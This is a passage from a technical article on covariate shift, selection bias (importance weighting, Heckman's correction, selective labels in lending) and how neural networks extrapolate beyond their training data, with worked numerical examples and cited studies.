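The figure of 1.2 is probably too low, but the sample is likely still worth far fewer than 10,000 examples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than the mean squared weight guarantees accurate estimates for any bounded quantity. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a milder threshold of about exp(KL) examples, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the training distribution. In the normal example KL is d²/2, so for d = 3 the threshold is exp(4.5), or about 90 examples. However, this threshold holds only to within orders of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact error bound behind it. For d = 3 and 10,000 examples,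 that bound allows an average relative error of 124%, which is too large to guarantee a useful estimate.

Several methods reduce the variance of the weights but add some bias. Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, λ = 0.5 gives weights proportional to the exact weights for a target of N(1.5, 1), so the model is fitted to a distribution halfway between the training distribution and the one it will be used on. The effective sample size rises from 1.2 to 1,054. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping the largest weights can also speed up learning if the cap is well chosen.

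Another approach is to base the weights only on the parts of the input that matter for the prediction. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that a shift in an irrelevant coordinate inflates the variance of the weights without changing the relation to be learned. If only one of the 100 coordinates affects y, weighting on that coordinate alone leaves 9,139 effective examples instead of 1.2. Their method learns a compact representation of the input from the labelled data, uses a classifier to estimate the weights in that representation, and then fits the predictor. It had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six data sets. If the representation drops anything relevant to y, p(y | representation) may differ between training and use, and the weights then no longer correct the shift.

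Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, keep all the features but apply the weights to smaller numbers. To estimate the average outcome in the target population, they first fit a regression g to the training data and then compute

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − g(xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ g(xⱼ′)

The second sum averages the regression's predictions over m target inputs, and the first uses weighted residuals to correct the regression's bias. Since residuals are usually smaller than outcomes, unstable weights add less error. All of these methods still assume that selection depends only on x.

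### Selection on the outcome

Suppose 2,000 applicants have identical files. Half are steady, with a 5% chance of default, and half are unsteady, with a 25% chance, so the true default rate for this file is 15%. Loan officers meet the applicants, recognise the steady ones and approve only them. The training set then holds 1,000 loans with 50 defaults, and the model learns a rate of 5%.

Importance weights computed from the file cannot change the 5% default rate. All 1,000 loans have the same x and therefore the same weight, so weighting multiplies the 50 defaults and the 950 repaid loans by the same number.

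Correct weights do exist in this example, but they depend on the outcome. Of the 300 applicants who would default, the officers approved 50, or one in six. Of the 1,700 who would repay, they approved 950. Counting each default 6 times and each repaid loan 1.79 times gives 300 defaults and 1,700 repaid loans, which is a default rate of 15%. But to find these weights, the lender would need to know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

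Economists and computer scientists call this situation *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a judge's earlier decisions censor the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool should predict. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the judge sees more than the recorded file. It obtains a single answer by assuming both that outcomes are missing at random given the file and that strict overlap holds.

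With no assumption about the rejected applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the overall default rate for the 2,000 applicants lies between 50/2,000 = 2.5% and 1,050/2,000 = 52.5%. More loans of the same kind would not narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) computes such ranges for tail risk, the average loss among the worst cases, and uses them to compare models and set risk limits. A lender can act on such a range if its upper end is acceptable.

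### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's method of 1979 replaces the range with a single estimate by modelling how selection and outcome are related. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, states it as two equations:

s = 1 if vᵀγ + u > 0, otherwise s = 0

y = f(x) + ε, recorded only if s = 1

The vector v contains the recorded variables that affect selection, γ their coefficients, and u everything unrecorded that affects it, such as an officer's impression. The errors u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where u has variance 1 and ε has standard deviation σ. Among the selected cases, the average outcome is then

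E[y | x, v, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσ · λ(vᵀγ), with λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The function λ is the *inverse Mills ratio*, the average of u among cases that were selected. A case with an 84% chance of selection needed little luck to get in, and λ is 0.29. At a 50% chance λ is 0.80, and at 16% it is 1.53. If ρ is zero, the extra term vanishes and ordinary regression is correct.

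The first of the two estimation steps fits a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) to all cases, selected or not. This gives an estimate of γ, which is used to compute λ for each selected case. The second step fits a regression to the selected cases, with λ as an extra input. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f(x), the relation in the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the second regression must be adapted.

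The method requires jointly normal errors and the inputs of the unselected cases. In practice it also needs an *instrument*, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to strict and lenient officers at random. Applicants with the same x then have different chances of approval, and the difference in default rates between the two officers' loans shows how the unrecorded factors that influence approval are related to default. Without an instrument, only the curved shape of λ distinguishes the effect of selection from the effect of x, and a flexible f can reproduce that shape.

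Howe tested this on simulated data with ρ = 0.9, looking at inputs with at most a 30% chance of selection. The 90% intervals from an ensemble of neural networks contained the true outcome only 64.4% of the time. Weighting the data using the exact selection probabilities lowered this coverage to 43.1%, because it gave the most influence to the cases least likely to be selected, whose errors selection had distorted most. The two-step correction reached 88.9%, with an average bias of 0.002, compared with 0.678 for the weighted ensemble. Without the instrument, the same correction reached only 40.3%, with a bias of 0.778. A version that fits both equations at once still reached 84.7% without the instrument, but only because its intervals were very wide; its bias was still 0.582.

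These simulations used jointly normal errors, so they show the correction at its best. Howe also imposed artificial selection on real housing and wine data, where the errors were not constructed to be normal. The two-step method remained the best calibrated in the regions selected against, but no method reached 90% coverage there.

### Several biased samples

Several samples with different biases can together reveal what each one lacks. Laforgue and Clémençon build on a method that the statistician Yehuda Vardi published in 1985. Sample k comes from the target distribution p(z), with z = (x, y), distorted by a known function ωₖ:

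pₖ(z) = ωₖ(z) · p(z) / Ωₖ, with Ωₖ = E_target[ωₖ(z)]

If λₖ is the share of sample k in the pooled data, an example z gets a weight proportional to

1 / Σₖ (λₖ/Ωₖ) · ωₖ(z)

Solving a system of equations built from the pooled data gives the unknown constants Ωₖ. This mainly requires that the samples together cover the target support and that they form a connected chain in which each sample overlaps with another.

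For instance, suppose one lender accepts everyone in the high and middle bands and another accepts everyone in the middle and low bands. The ratio of high-band to middle-band applicants is 3:4 in the first lender's file, and the ratio of middle-band to low-band applicants is 4:3 in the second's. Because both files include the middle band, the ratios can be combined into 3:4:3, the correct proportions for the whole population. If the second lender accepted only the low band, the files would still give the default rate in every band, but not how common the low band is.

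The functions ωₖ may depend on the outcome, which goes beyond covariate shift. In one of Laforgue and Clémençon's examples, durations are recorded only up to a known limit. They prove that learning from the reweighted pool is as fast, up to constants, as learning from an unbiased sample. But the functions have to be known, and nobody can write down ωₖ when a loan officer selects applicants by intuition. Laforgue and Clémençon state that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the bias arose.

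### Bounding the damage

Hospitals rarely have a known selection function or a second sample with the right overlap. The upper bound by Liu and colleagues asks for less. Let A stand for the selection variables with full records from the target population, and B for those with only means and variances there. The bound is

target loss ≤ E_train[w(A) · r · ℓ(h(x), y)]

The factor w(A) is an ordinary importance weight. The factor r is the maximum of p(x, y | A, B) over all values of B, divided by p(x, y | A), both computed from the training data. It replaces the unknown distribution of B with the worst case for each example. The method chooses B by finding the variables that selection weights must include to reproduce the published means and variances.

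Liu and colleagues simulated selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health database. The estimated bound was valid in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the best alternative, and in 95% of cases it exceeded the true log loss by no more than 0.17. They then treated records from a single Boston hospital as the biased sample and All of Us as the target. The bound came close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and diabetes, where they could check it.

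The bound holds only if the training records contain every variable that affects selection, so it would not account for the loan officer's unrecorded impressions. When the sample is small or selection is strong, some combinations of values are missing from the data, and the estimate can fall below the true loss. The team advises against relying on the bound in these cases until more data are available.

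### Why large networks often ignore the weights

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. The result was similar for a language network trained to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty.

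A network that fits every training example has no errors to trade off, so reweighting the examples does not change the result. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this for squared loss in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the examples, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. The same holds approximately for very wide networks, and also when the example weights change during training. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

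Classification networks usually train with cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero, but the outcome is similar. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for Byrd and Lipton's observation. The main idea is visible in a single term. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a margin m, the loss is roughly exp(−m), and a weight of 256 gives

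256 · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 5.5))

The weight is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. As training continues, the margins grow without limit and this fixed reduction becomes negligible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, concluded that this happens because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. If the loss falls as 1/m instead, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which remains significant however large the margins become. In their image experiments, this type of weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Based on their theory for linear classifiers, they recommend weights equal to the cube of the class imbalance, which are far larger than the usual ones.

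Another solution is to re-weight the loss and stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, distinctions supported by fewer examples take longer to learn, and loss weights even out the learning speeds without changing the solution that training eventually reaches.

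Weights still affect models that cannot fit every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose them when developers retrain only a network's last layer, which may have too few parameters for a perfect fit. But the effect can be modest even in such models. In the logistic regressions of *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026), weighting the classes mostly shifted the intercept and barely changed the direction that separates them, which is nearly the same as applying the prevalence correction after training.

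### What no method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál, 2010) shows that some plausible conditions are not enough for learning under shift. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), one of its results is that a learner's error in the target distribution can exceed one half with high probability, even when the two distributions differ only by covariate shift and are hard for the available models to tell apart.

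For example, the training inputs could be the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the target inputs the even ones, with models that divide the number line at a single threshold. Any interval contains almost equal shares of both sets, so no such model can separate them much better than chance. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because a fixed rule assigns a label to every number. But the labels of the odd numbers do not constrain those of the even numbers. Reversing every even number's label would leave the training data, and so the learner's predictions, unchanged. Its error rates on the even numbers under the two labellings therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

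Learning becomes possible if one also assumes that a single available model does well on both distributions. According to the survey, the covariate shift assumption is then redundant. However, nobody can check that such a model exists without labelled target data. Smoothness assumptions can also help. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) cites guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods that hold when there is sufficient support and nearby inputs usually share a label.

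Researchers disagree about how much these negative results matter in practice. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that a well-known hardness proof by Ben-David and colleagues shows only that some shifted problems are infeasible, and that the proof does not cover the problems people care about, which a learner could solve efficiently without the shift. This is a fair objection to the claim that the theorems rule out all learning under shift, but it does not help a lender with no low-band loans.

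### Collecting the missing data

The lender can instead approve some of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approved 100 randomly chosen applicants in the low band, it would estimate their default rate at about 60%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. Monedo's randomly approved loans served this purpose.

The same approach solves the problem of the 2,000 identical files. The officers approve the 1,000 steady applicants as before, and the lender approves a random tenth of the 1,000 they reject. On average, 25 of these 100 extra loans default. Each extra loan represents ten rejected applicants, so it gets a weight of 10, and the estimated rate is (50 + 25 × 10)/2,000 = 15%, with a standard error of about two points. The lender doesn't need to know what the officers noticed, because it set the probability of the random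 approvals itself.

Such data cost money. Here, the extra loans default at a rate of 25% instead of 5%. In medicine or criminal justice, making decisions at random may be unacceptable. For a limited budget, *Hidden Tails* suggests estimating how much obtaining each group's missing outcomes would narrow the range of possible risks, dividing that by the cost of obtaining them, and starting with the group with the highest ratio.

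## What does a model predict where it has no training data?

The loans on file could not show how often the lender's low-band applicants would default, so the model's prediction for them depended on its functional form. Predictions outside the training data also depend on a model's inputs and how it was trained. These predictions follow known patterns, so one can often tell in advance what kind of prediction a model will make, but not whether it will be right.

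### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose the training data are exact values of sin x for x between −π and π. The function

f(x) = sin x + c · max(0, x − π)²

fits them perfectly for every c, because the second term is zero up to π. At x = 2π it can take any value, depending on c, and no amount of data from the training interval helps to choose c.

The alternatives can also be quite ordinary functions. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9:

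x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

At x = π the two differ by 0.007. At x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Two networks of the same type were trained on sine values from −π to π, one with x as input and the other with the pair (sin x, cos x). Inside that interval, both had an average relative error of 0.3%. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The pair places every x on a circle, and the training interval already covers the whole circle, so the second network only has to interpolate.

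The second network succeeded because the true function was periodic. Its error outside the interval was 99.8% when measured against the polynomial. Pretraining can also determine how a model extrapolates. The forecasting model TimesFM continued the sine values as a sine, with an error of 8.9%. It also continued the polynomial's values as a sine, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial.

Noise makes the candidates harder to tell apart. Suppose two functions have a root-mean-square difference of d over the training inputs, and each of n observations has normal noise with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method of choosing between the functions can guarantee a success rate above

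Φ(√n · d / 2σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For the sine and the polynomial, d is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 53% for 100 observations and 77% for 10,000, and a million would separate them almost perfectly. For two functions that differ only in the constant c above, d is zero, and the limit stays at 50% however large n becomes.

### Four answers at x = 10

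Suppose the true function is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3. The table shows idealised behaviours at x = 10, not measured results.

| Behaviour outside the data | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|
| Continue the quadratic (the truth) | 100 |
| Leave the edge in a straight line with slope 6 | 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 |
| Repeat the value at the edge, like a decision tree | about 9 |
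| Return the training average | 3 |

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* that a decision tree's predictions cannot lie outside the range of the training outputs, because the tree predicts group averages. To address this, they fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, in each group and use it for inputs far from the group's data. On a synthetic curve, the modified tree continued the upward trend with widening error bands.

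Real networks only roughly match the table. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² over the same interval, using different activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit). With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the predictions flattened near 20 on one side of the interval and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in language models, the predictions became straight lines with slopes of 5.5 and −5.9. At x = 200 the GELU network predicted about 1,100, close to the idealised line's 1,191 but far from the true value of 40,000.

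### Why many networks continue in straight lines

The most common activation function in the theory of extrapolation is the ReLU, max(0, z). A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Along a ray x = tv from the origin, the quantity inside each unit is t(wᵢ · v) + bᵢ. Once t is large enough, the sign of this quantity stops changing, so each unit outputs either zero or a straight line in t, and their sum is also a straight line.

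This argument only shows that the network eventually becomes linear, possibly very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that it happens quickly. At a distance t along the ray, the slope of the prediction differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers networks with two layers of weights and squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Under these conditions, training is equivalent to a form of kernel regression that mathematicians can analyse exactly. The team also found the same behaviour in finite networks across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Straight lines fitted to these networks' predictions outside the training range explained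 more than 99% of the variance.

The theorem does not guarantee that the final slope is correct, even when the true function is linear. To guarantee that, Xu and colleagues also require the training support to contain a connected region extending from the origin in every direction, such as a cube around the origin. Given enough data, the network then learns the true linear function everywhere. Ordinary linear regression has a weaker data requirement because it can fit only one slope per input. A ReLU network can have different slopes for positive and negative x, so data from positive x alone do not determine its slope for negative x. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or never varied.

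Selection on the inputs can therefore harm extrapolation even if it leaves p(y | x) unchanged and the relation between x and y is simple. Xu and colleagues mention image collections in which camels appear only in deserts. Such a collection lacks some combinations of animal and background, so it doesn't cover some directions in the input space.

### Building in the right shape

Since a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear relation, one remedy is to compute the nonlinear part before the data reaches the model. In the quadratic example, a developer could give the model x² as its input. The training inputs would then run from 0 to 9, y would be linear in the input, and extending that line to an input of 100 would give the right answer.

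Xu and colleagues apply this idea to finding shortest paths in a network of roads. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats the update

d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of ( d[k−1][v] + w(v, u) )

where d[k][u] is the shortest distance to place u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network also updates each node from its neighbours, usually by summing their contributions. If it takes the minimum instead, its trainable parts only have to learn an addition, which is linear. With sums, they would have to imitate the minimum itself. In the experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to larger graphs and unseen road lengths, while those with sums did not. For predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, the team changed the inputs instead, supplying each pair's masses and positions already combined as in Newton's law. This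 added no information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

Suitable inputs do not always enable a model to predict well outside its training data. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets around other stars. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of orbital distance and stellar mass. The training set contained 1,881 planets orbiting at less than half the Earth-Sun distance, and the test set contained 481 planets further out.

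| Inputs and model | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values, neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Logarithms, neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Logarithms, linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

A nearly correct assumption can also be hard to tell from a correct one. In another of the team's experiments, on functions periodic in several inputs, a network whose assumed frequency was 10% too low had about half the error of one with the exact frequency inside the training window (0.004 against 0.008). Outside the window, its error rose to 0.258, while the error of the exact version was 0.008. Applying the correct transformation to only some of four linked inputs gave worse extrapolation than applying it to none of them.

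### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Networks that process images or text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that these networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift towards the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction that ignores the input. With squared loss, this is the training mean, and with log loss, it is the share of each label in the training set. With a Gaussian loss, for which the network predicts both a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean and spread.

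The team tested eight data sets with these three losses, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network had been trained on as photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each test set from the training set. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the optimal constant solution, across the losses and types of network. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker, because the team kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model may well be less confident on misclassified reviews even when they are familiar.

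Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to shrinking features. Each layer multiplies the features φ it receives by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, giving Wφ + b before the activation. After training, W responds mainly to the few directions in which the features of training examples lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so Wφ is smaller than it is for training examples, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The biases don't shrink, because they don't depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

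It is less clear why the biases add up to that constant. In a simplified network with two classes and a single bias, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same label proportions as the whole training set, but the theory does not guarantee that they do.

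The team also reports two exceptions, in which the features grew instead of shrinking. The first was a set of handwritten digits with small adversarial changes, chosen to make the classifier fail. The second involved a network that estimates age from faces. Its predictions reverted when the team blurred the photographs, but the predicted ages rose when the team added speckled "impulse" noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

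### Do the two results conflict?

Xu and colleagues predict outputs that keep growing, and Kang and colleagues outputs that settle at a constant. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose all training inputs lie along one direction in a space with many dimensions, and the trained model is

f(x) = 2x₁ + b

where x₁ is the component of the input along that direction. An input 10 units long in the training direction gives 20 + b, and a longer one gives more. An input of any length at right angles to the training direction gives b. The output grows if one stretches the input and falls back to the bias if one turns it.

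The theorem of Xu and colleagues describes what happens as an input vector grows longer in a fixed direction, whereas blur, sketches and unfamiliar objects mostly change the vector's direction. The theory of Kang and colleagues also limits inputs to a maximum length. Without that limit, their simplified network would show linear growth too, because doubling its input doubles its output, apart from the final bias.

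The number of dimensions affects whether an input is more likely to leave the training data by stretching or by turning. With a single input, as in the x² example, leaving the training interval always means stretching. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, along any given direction, so most departures are turns. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be stretched. The exceptions are consistent with this explanation, because an adversarial change probably aligns the input with the network's weights. The outcome depends on how strongly the weights respond to an input, which can differ from how strange the input looks.

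Rocha and colleagues also reconcile the two results by distinguishing regression from classification. They claim unbounded growth only for regression networks without normalisation, and note that softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, prevents it. But softmax does not produce reversion. If the scores grow at different rates along a ray, one probability approaches 100%. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Matthias Hein's group that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

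Layer normalisation limits how large predictions can grow. It rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, so making an already large input ten times larger changes little. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that in infinitely wide networks, one normalisation layer keeps the average prediction over random starting weights bounded at any distance from the data. In their experiments on a sine, a line and a parabola, networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it soon levelled off. A network with the layer therefore cannot follow even a straight line indefinitely. However, a bounded prediction is not necessarily the optimal constant solution, and Kang and colleagues found that features shrank similarly with and without normalisation, so normalisation cannot be the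 main cause of reversion.

### When label proportions decide the answer

A network that reverts completely predicts the label proportions in its training data, whatever the input. Suppose the lender's model reads scanned documents, and those of low-band applicants look unlike anything on file. If it reverted completely, the model would predict a default rate of 14.6% for these applicants, the rate among the loans on file, although their true rate is 60%. If the lender had first balanced its file to contain equal numbers of defaults and repaid loans, the model would predict 50%.

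A reverted prediction is different from a cautious answer to an uninformative input, because the documents may contain a great deal of information about the applicant that the network fails to detect. Replacing the training proportions with those of the target population would not solve the problem either, because unfamiliar cases may default at a different rate from the population as a whole.

Developers can use reversion by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten image classes in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A network trained to predict these rewards has an optimal constant solution of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because its optimal constant solution covers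 only the ten classes.

When a language model is asked an unfamiliar question, its predictions can follow the proportions of answers in a small part of its training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, further trained the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

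The team repeated the test on trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, how often the model gave that answer did not depend on familiarity. Two training sets with the same proportion of "I don't know" labels can therefore lead to different answers to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

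### What licenses extrapolation

One assumption that permits guarantees outside the data is that a derivative of a given order stays within the range it has in the data. Engelke and colleagues attribute this assumption to Niklas Pfister and Peter Bühlmann. For x² on [−3, 3], the first derivative lies between −6 and 6. If it stays in that range, the value at x = 10 must lie between 9 − 6 × 7 = −33 and 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, which excludes the true value of 100. The second derivative is 2 throughout the data. If it stays at 2, the value at x = 10 must be 9 + 6 × 7 + ½ × 2 × 7² = 100. Both assumptions are compatible with the data, so we cannot tell from the data which one holds outside [−3, 3].

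**Smoothness.** A much stronger assumption is that the function is holomorphic, meaning it can be extended to complex inputs and is differentiable there. Exact values on an interval then determine the function everywhere it can be extended. This assumption excludes the term c · max(0, x − π)² with c ≠ 0, because its second derivative jumps at π. In practice the values are not exact, and small errors can grow quickly outside the interval. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays within ±0.001 on [−1, 1] can reach 7.6 at x = 1.5.

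Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that stable extrapolation is possible for certain holomorphic functions of many variables. In training, every variable lies between −1 and 1, and in use it may range from −ω to ω. The function must depend less and less on later variables. Numbers bᵢ measure this dependence, and a number ε sets how much of it the theory tolerates. If the bᵢ also fall fast enough, the condition is

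(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σᵢ bᵢ < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

With m training examples, the error throughout the larger region then falls as (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p), apart from a noise term. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives a faster rate but a stricter condition. For p = ½, the error falls roughly as 1/m, and the sum of the bᵢ must be below 0.36ε to reach ω = 1.1, 0.06ε to reach 1.5 and 0.02ε to reach 2.

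Common error bounds for distribution shift include a penalty for the distance between the training and target distributions, and more data does not reduce this penalty. The new bound has no such penalty and holds for any target distribution inside the larger region, but it assumes that training finds the best fit within a specially constructed family of polynomials or networks. In experiments with more standard networks, the error outside the training region also fell as data increased, though more slowly than the error inside.

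The data cannot confirm that a function is holomorphic, because a kink just outside the training region would not affect the data inside it. The justification has to come from theory, and mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations are holomorphic. One can apply the method without knowing the bᵢ, but must know them to determine how far its predictions are reliable.

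**Regular tails.** Extreme value theory assumes that the far tail of a distribution has a simple shape. Above a high threshold u, under weak conditions,

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ is a scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. Statisticians estimate both from the k largest observations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 independent measurements of a river exceed 5 metres, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. The level with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded is then

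5 + (0.5/0.1) · (1,000^0.1 − 1) ≈ 10 metres

The factor 1,000 is the ratio of the two exceedance probabilities, 1% and 0.001%. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of γ is about 0.11. The level would be 8.5 metres if γ were 0 and 12.5 metres if γ were 0.2, so we can extrapolate with the formula, but with a wide margin of error.

Engelke and colleagues describe similar results for predicting one variable from extreme values of another. After both variables are transformed to the same standard distribution, the median of the output is often close to a linear function of the input for large inputs. The error remains under control up to a limit that depends on the sample size. For classification, the theory assumes that an input's length and direction become nearly independent far from the origin. The best classifier there depends only on direction, so a classifier trained on moderately extreme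 cases can be applied to more extreme ones.

An analyst can partly test these assumptions by checking whether the largest observations follow the formula and whether the estimate of γ stays stable as the threshold rises. These checks cannot test the assumptions beyond the largest observation, and they also assume that selection has not distorted the tail. If the gauge fails whenever the river rises above 8 metres, the record will contain no levels above 8 metres, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they do not occur.

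**Known transformations.** In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) assume that a new task differs from a known one by a kind of change that also occurs between training tasks. In their example, a model trained on the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60 has to predict the path at 65. Their method starts from the known path at 60, the "anchor", and applies a change of +5, whose effect it learns from pairs of training tasks such as 40 and 45 or 50 and 55.

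The anchor and the change are both familiar, but their combination is new, so the prediction still requires a form of extrapolation. On level ground without air resistance, a cannonball's range is proportional to the square of its speed. Increasing the speed from 40 to 45 adds 425 units of range, from 50 to 55 adds 525, and from 60 to 65 adds 625. The model therefore has to learn how the effect of "+5" depends on the anchor, because a fixed effect would fail, and that dependence has to continue beyond the training range.

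This approach can be checked more directly than the other two if a few examples from the new task are available. In harder cases, the method uses these examples to choose the combination of anchor and change that predicts them best. If even the best combination fits poorly, that suggests the new task is not related to the known ones in the assumed way.

### Testing at the edge of the data

When no examples from outside the training range are available, one can hold out the outermost data and test on it. In the quadratic example, one could train on inputs from −2 to 2 and test at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Continuing the quadratic gives 9, a straight line from the edge at x = 2 gives 8, a decision tree gives about 4, and the training average is 1.3. The four methods rank in the same order as at x = 10.

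Aguilar and colleagues compared this kind of test with ordinary cross-validation, which holds out examples from inside the training window. The true function was a sine, and each method selected among four sets of input features. Validation just beyond the training window selected the periodic features in all 300 trials, while cross-validation selected them in 81% of trials and polynomials of degree 7 or 9 in the rest. Validating beyond the window works only if the candidates' predictions already differ within the held-out strip, and it would miss any change that begins further out.

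## How can one tell whether an input lies outside the training data?

Validating at the edge of the data requires knowing where the edge is. With a single input, it lies at the smallest and largest training values. The usual extension to several inputs is the convex hull, which contains every point x that is a weighted average of training points:

x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. Many authors call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides prediction outside the hull into two kinds. If all the training points lie on a plane, a point on that plane but outside the hull requires extrapolation, and a point off the plane requires "hyperpolation". Turning an input at right angles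 to the only training direction, as in the previous section, is an example of hyperpolation.

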